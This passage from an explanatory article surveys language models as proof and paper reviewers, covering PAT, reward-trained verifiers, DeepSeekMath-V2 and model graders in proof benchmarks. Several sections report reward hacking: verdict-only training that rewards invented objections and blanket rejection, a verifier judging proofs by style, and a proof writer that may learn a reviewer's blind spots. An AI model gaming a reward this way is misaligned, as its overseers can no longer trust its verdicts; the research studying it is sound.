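Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, each of which had led to a correction or retraction. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors, and PAT, using the same model, found 89.7%. The errors were real rather than planted, which makes the result more convincing than most. However, the corrections and retractions were already public, so the model may have been trained on some of them. The comparison also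 doesn't separate the effect of dividing the paper from that of extra computation, and it doesn't measure false alarms.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Kong and colleagues trained their verifier by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many reviews and becomes more likely to write the kinds that earn a high reward. They started from Intern-S2-Preview, one of the weakest reviewers in their benchmark, and used about 2,000 expert annotations. They measured each stage on the same 94 proofs.

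| Stage | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 0.7 |
| Reward for the right verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 | 0.8 |
| Reward for the right reasons too | 66.1 | 72.1 | 1.0 |
| More annotated proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 1.0 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 1.6 |
| Eight readings, all must accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 | 1.2 |

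The second row shows why rewarding only the verdict is not enough. Suppose a proof leaves out a case. One review names the missing case, and another rejects the proof because of a nonexistent algebra mistake. Both reviews have the right verdict and get the same reward, so training encourages invented objections as much as real ones. Most of the annotated proofs were flawed, so a reviewer could also increase its reward by rejecting more often. The verdict-only reward made this reviewer much stricter but hardly changed d′, which measures discernment separately from strictness.

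Kong and colleagues rewarded reasons by having another model compare each review with the experts' notes, as in their benchmark. The catch rate was almost five percentage points higher than with the verdict-only reward. That difference is only about three proofs on this test set, so the result is weak evidence by itself.

Mahdavi and colleagues provide stronger evidence that verdict-only training can mislead. After they trained Qwen3-30B this way, the share of correct proofs among those it accepted rose from 23% to 54%. But when they tested it on solutions with known final answers, half of them right, the share of correct solutions among those it accepted rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the margin of error, while its acceptance rate fell from 67% to 17%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect the model had learned to recognise the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, more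 than to check the mathematics.

Kong and colleagues got the largest gain in discernment from adding correct proofs to the training data. They had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' suggestions, and kept about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models accepted. A repaired proof probably looks much like the flawed original, so a reviewer that judges by appearance will get one of them wrong.

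The finished verifier beat GPT-5.5 even with a single reading, although it started from a far weaker model. Part of its advantage may come from having learned the experts' standard, since some of its training material came from the same benchmark as the test proofs. It may do less well on proofs from elsewhere.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a similar approach at a larger scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to review proofs and added a second layer of review, which it calls meta-verification, to check the reviewer's complaints. This greatly reduced the number of complaints about errors that didn't exist. DeepSeek also used the reviewer to train a model that writes proofs. As the proofs became harder to check, it used more computation to review them and turned the results into new training labels, without human annotators. If repeated reviews all miss the same kind of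 error, however, extra computation will still label the flawed proofs as correct, and the next reviewer will be trained on those labels.

Human labels take a lot of work and are imperfect too. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with olympiad backgrounds spent four weeks grading more than 5,000 machine-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which means each was wrong on about one proof in 20 if their mistakes were independent. The researchers trained a small model with eight billion parameters on these labels, and it agreed with the judges on 88.1% of test proofs, close to GPT-5's 90.8%.

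Some of that agreement may come from superficial cues. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise accepts the proof if it contains three hyphens in a row. The rule was right on 65% of the corpus's test proofs, more than GPT-4.1. Models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, often separate sections with hyphens. A reviewer trained on such a collection can improve its score by learning which model probably wrote a proof.

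### Evidence that someone else can check

A reviewer can also supply a witness, which is evidence that lets others confirm the reviewer is right without having to trust it. The list [-4, -2] is a witness against the function `largest`, because anyone can run the function on it and see the wrong result. Counterexamples, failing tests and formal proofs are all witnesses.

PAT produced a counterexample for a paper on dual Banach spaces, a kind of vector space studied in analysis. The paper relied on a false general claim about maps between certain spaces. The model accepted the claim in a single call, while PAT constructed a specific map for which the claim fails. This counterexample invalidated the paper's main theorem. A mathematician who doubts the review only has to check that map.

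Witnesses are most useful against false claims, and are harder to find when a proof reaches a true conclusion without justifying it. Unjustified conclusions are a kind of reasoning error, and reasoning errors were the largest group of errors that GPT-5.5 missed in Kong and colleagues' benchmark. For example, the conclusion of the flawed proof about the circle's perimeter is true, so it has no counterexample. The witness can instead be an argument with the same flaw that reaches a false conclusion, such as the proof that 1 is the largest positive integer.

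Someone who ignores every complaint without a witness would therefore miss many real gaps. Witnesses are more useful for sorting complaints, so that people spend their time on the ones that nobody can settle by running a program or checking an example. Jin and Chen's filter did this for code by running each proposed fix.

For an acceptance, the only comparable evidence is a formal proof or a check of every possible case. Where an exact tool such as a program verifier or Lean's kernel can do the job, it should replace the model's judgement. But somebody first has to put the problem into a form the tool accepts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to do this automatically in *TCSAlgBench* for 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. Only 221 of the resulting Lean statements compiled and passed two checks run by models. One compared a back-translation of each statement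 with the original, and the other screened for statements that are trivially true. Even these 221 are provisional, and they formalise only the theorems' statements, not their proofs.

### Feedback for authors before a deadline

In November 2025, Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) to authors preparing papers for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The feedback went only to the authors and played no part in acceptance decisions. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors had opted in for more than 80% of submitted papers.

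Jayaram and colleagues later published a survey with 124 responses. Of the respondents, 97% would use the tool again and 93% found it very or mostly helpful. About one in nine said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. One author had to add seven or eight pages to repair a bug the team had overlooked for months.

Only 56% said that the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. A common complaint was that the tool called a correct argument wrong. This apparently did not bother the authors much, because they knew their own proofs and could dismiss a bad objection quickly. A conference reviewer who relied on the same report would find that harder, and a wrong objection could keep an author's paper out of the conference.

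The survey cannot show how many errors PAT missed, because authors who got a clean report had no way of knowing whether their proofs were right. The people who answered may also have been more satisfied than those who didn't.

ICML, a large machine learning conference, offered a broader version of PAT in January 2026 and sent feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour. Of 733 respondents, 35% reported a substantial gap in their theory, three times the share at STOC. Jayaram and colleagues think the share was higher because proofs at ICML are less rigorous. The feedback also led 31% of respondents to run new experiments, though the two groups may overlap.

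*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes the prompt behind the STOC feedback, which told the model to write a review, criticise its own findings, check that each claimed error was real, revise the review, and repeat the process. Ma and colleagues found little benefit from a similar step in grading olympiad proofs. When o3 reflected on its first grade, its average error fell only from 1.11 to 1.06 points, and a third step brought no further improvement. The method may work better for checking specific claimed errors than for adjusting a grade.

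With this prompt, Gemini found at least one important error. According to research notes from the security firm zkSecurity, two cryptographers had announced a way to build very short proofs for every problem in NP, based on a standard assumption, and their field celebrated the result. A few days later, they withdrew the main claim because Gemini had found a bug that they could not fix. They had to confirm the bug, but they did not have to find it themselves.

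For code, the record in the field is more mixed: curl's maintainers rejected most of the reports from Anthropic's scanning service that they assessed.

### Models as graders in research benchmarks

Researchers also use models as reviewers when they need to grade more proofs than people can read. TCS-Bench contains 300 theorems from papers at leading computer science conferences. Its grader has access to the published proof, calls Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, four times, and accepts a submitted proof if at least three of the four verdicts are favourable. This rule is more lenient than the one Kong and colleagues use and tolerates one false alarm.

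Paparas and colleagues report that the grader was right on more than 90% of 100 expert-labelled proofs, half of which were correct. They describe this set as held out, but they also seem to have used it to tune the grader's prompt. If so, the grader may do worse on new proofs.

Even a grader that is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect proofs would distort the results somewhat. GPT-5.6 Pro's measured score of 68% would correspond to a true success rate of about 73%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 30% to about 25%. Errors of this size would not change which model scores higher. But if stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch, their scores will be too high relative to weaker models' scores.

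On the same benchmark, a reviewer also helped choose between two proofs. Google's proof-writing system solved 162 problems with one Gemini model and 165 with another. When the system used the second model's critiques of the first model's proof to choose which of the two to submit, the total rose to 213. Always choosing a correct proof when there was one would have given 217. Here too, a different model was a better critic than the model that wrote the proof.

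TCSAlgBench gives its grader no reference proof, so the grading is closer to reviewing new work. Each result that the proof cites is first compared with the original source. Three calls to GPT-5.5 then judge the proof, which passes if at least two verdicts are favourable. To test how much the results depended on the grader, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 regrade the proofs that GPT-5.5 had produced with its work organised in four different ways.

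| How GPT-5.5 worked | Problems solved according to GPT-5.5 | Problems solved according to Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with revisable lemmas | 101 | 103 |
| Tree search over subproblems | 96 | 84 |
| One split into subproblems | 93 | 96 |
| Discussion between author and critic | 84 | 72 |

Planning came first under both graders, but tree search fell from second to third. Without expert labels, there is no way to tell which grader was right about the proofs they disagreed on. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct, but with so small a sample, the share of accepted proofs that are correct could be as low as 74%.

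These totals count a problem as solved if the grader accepts any of five attempts, which also gives the grader five chances to make a mistake. If it catches 98% of flawed proofs and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of five flawed proofs about 10% of the time. That matters when the best system solves only a quarter of the problems. An author trained against a reviewer gets many more than five attempts, so it may learn what the reviewer misses instead of how to write correct proofs.
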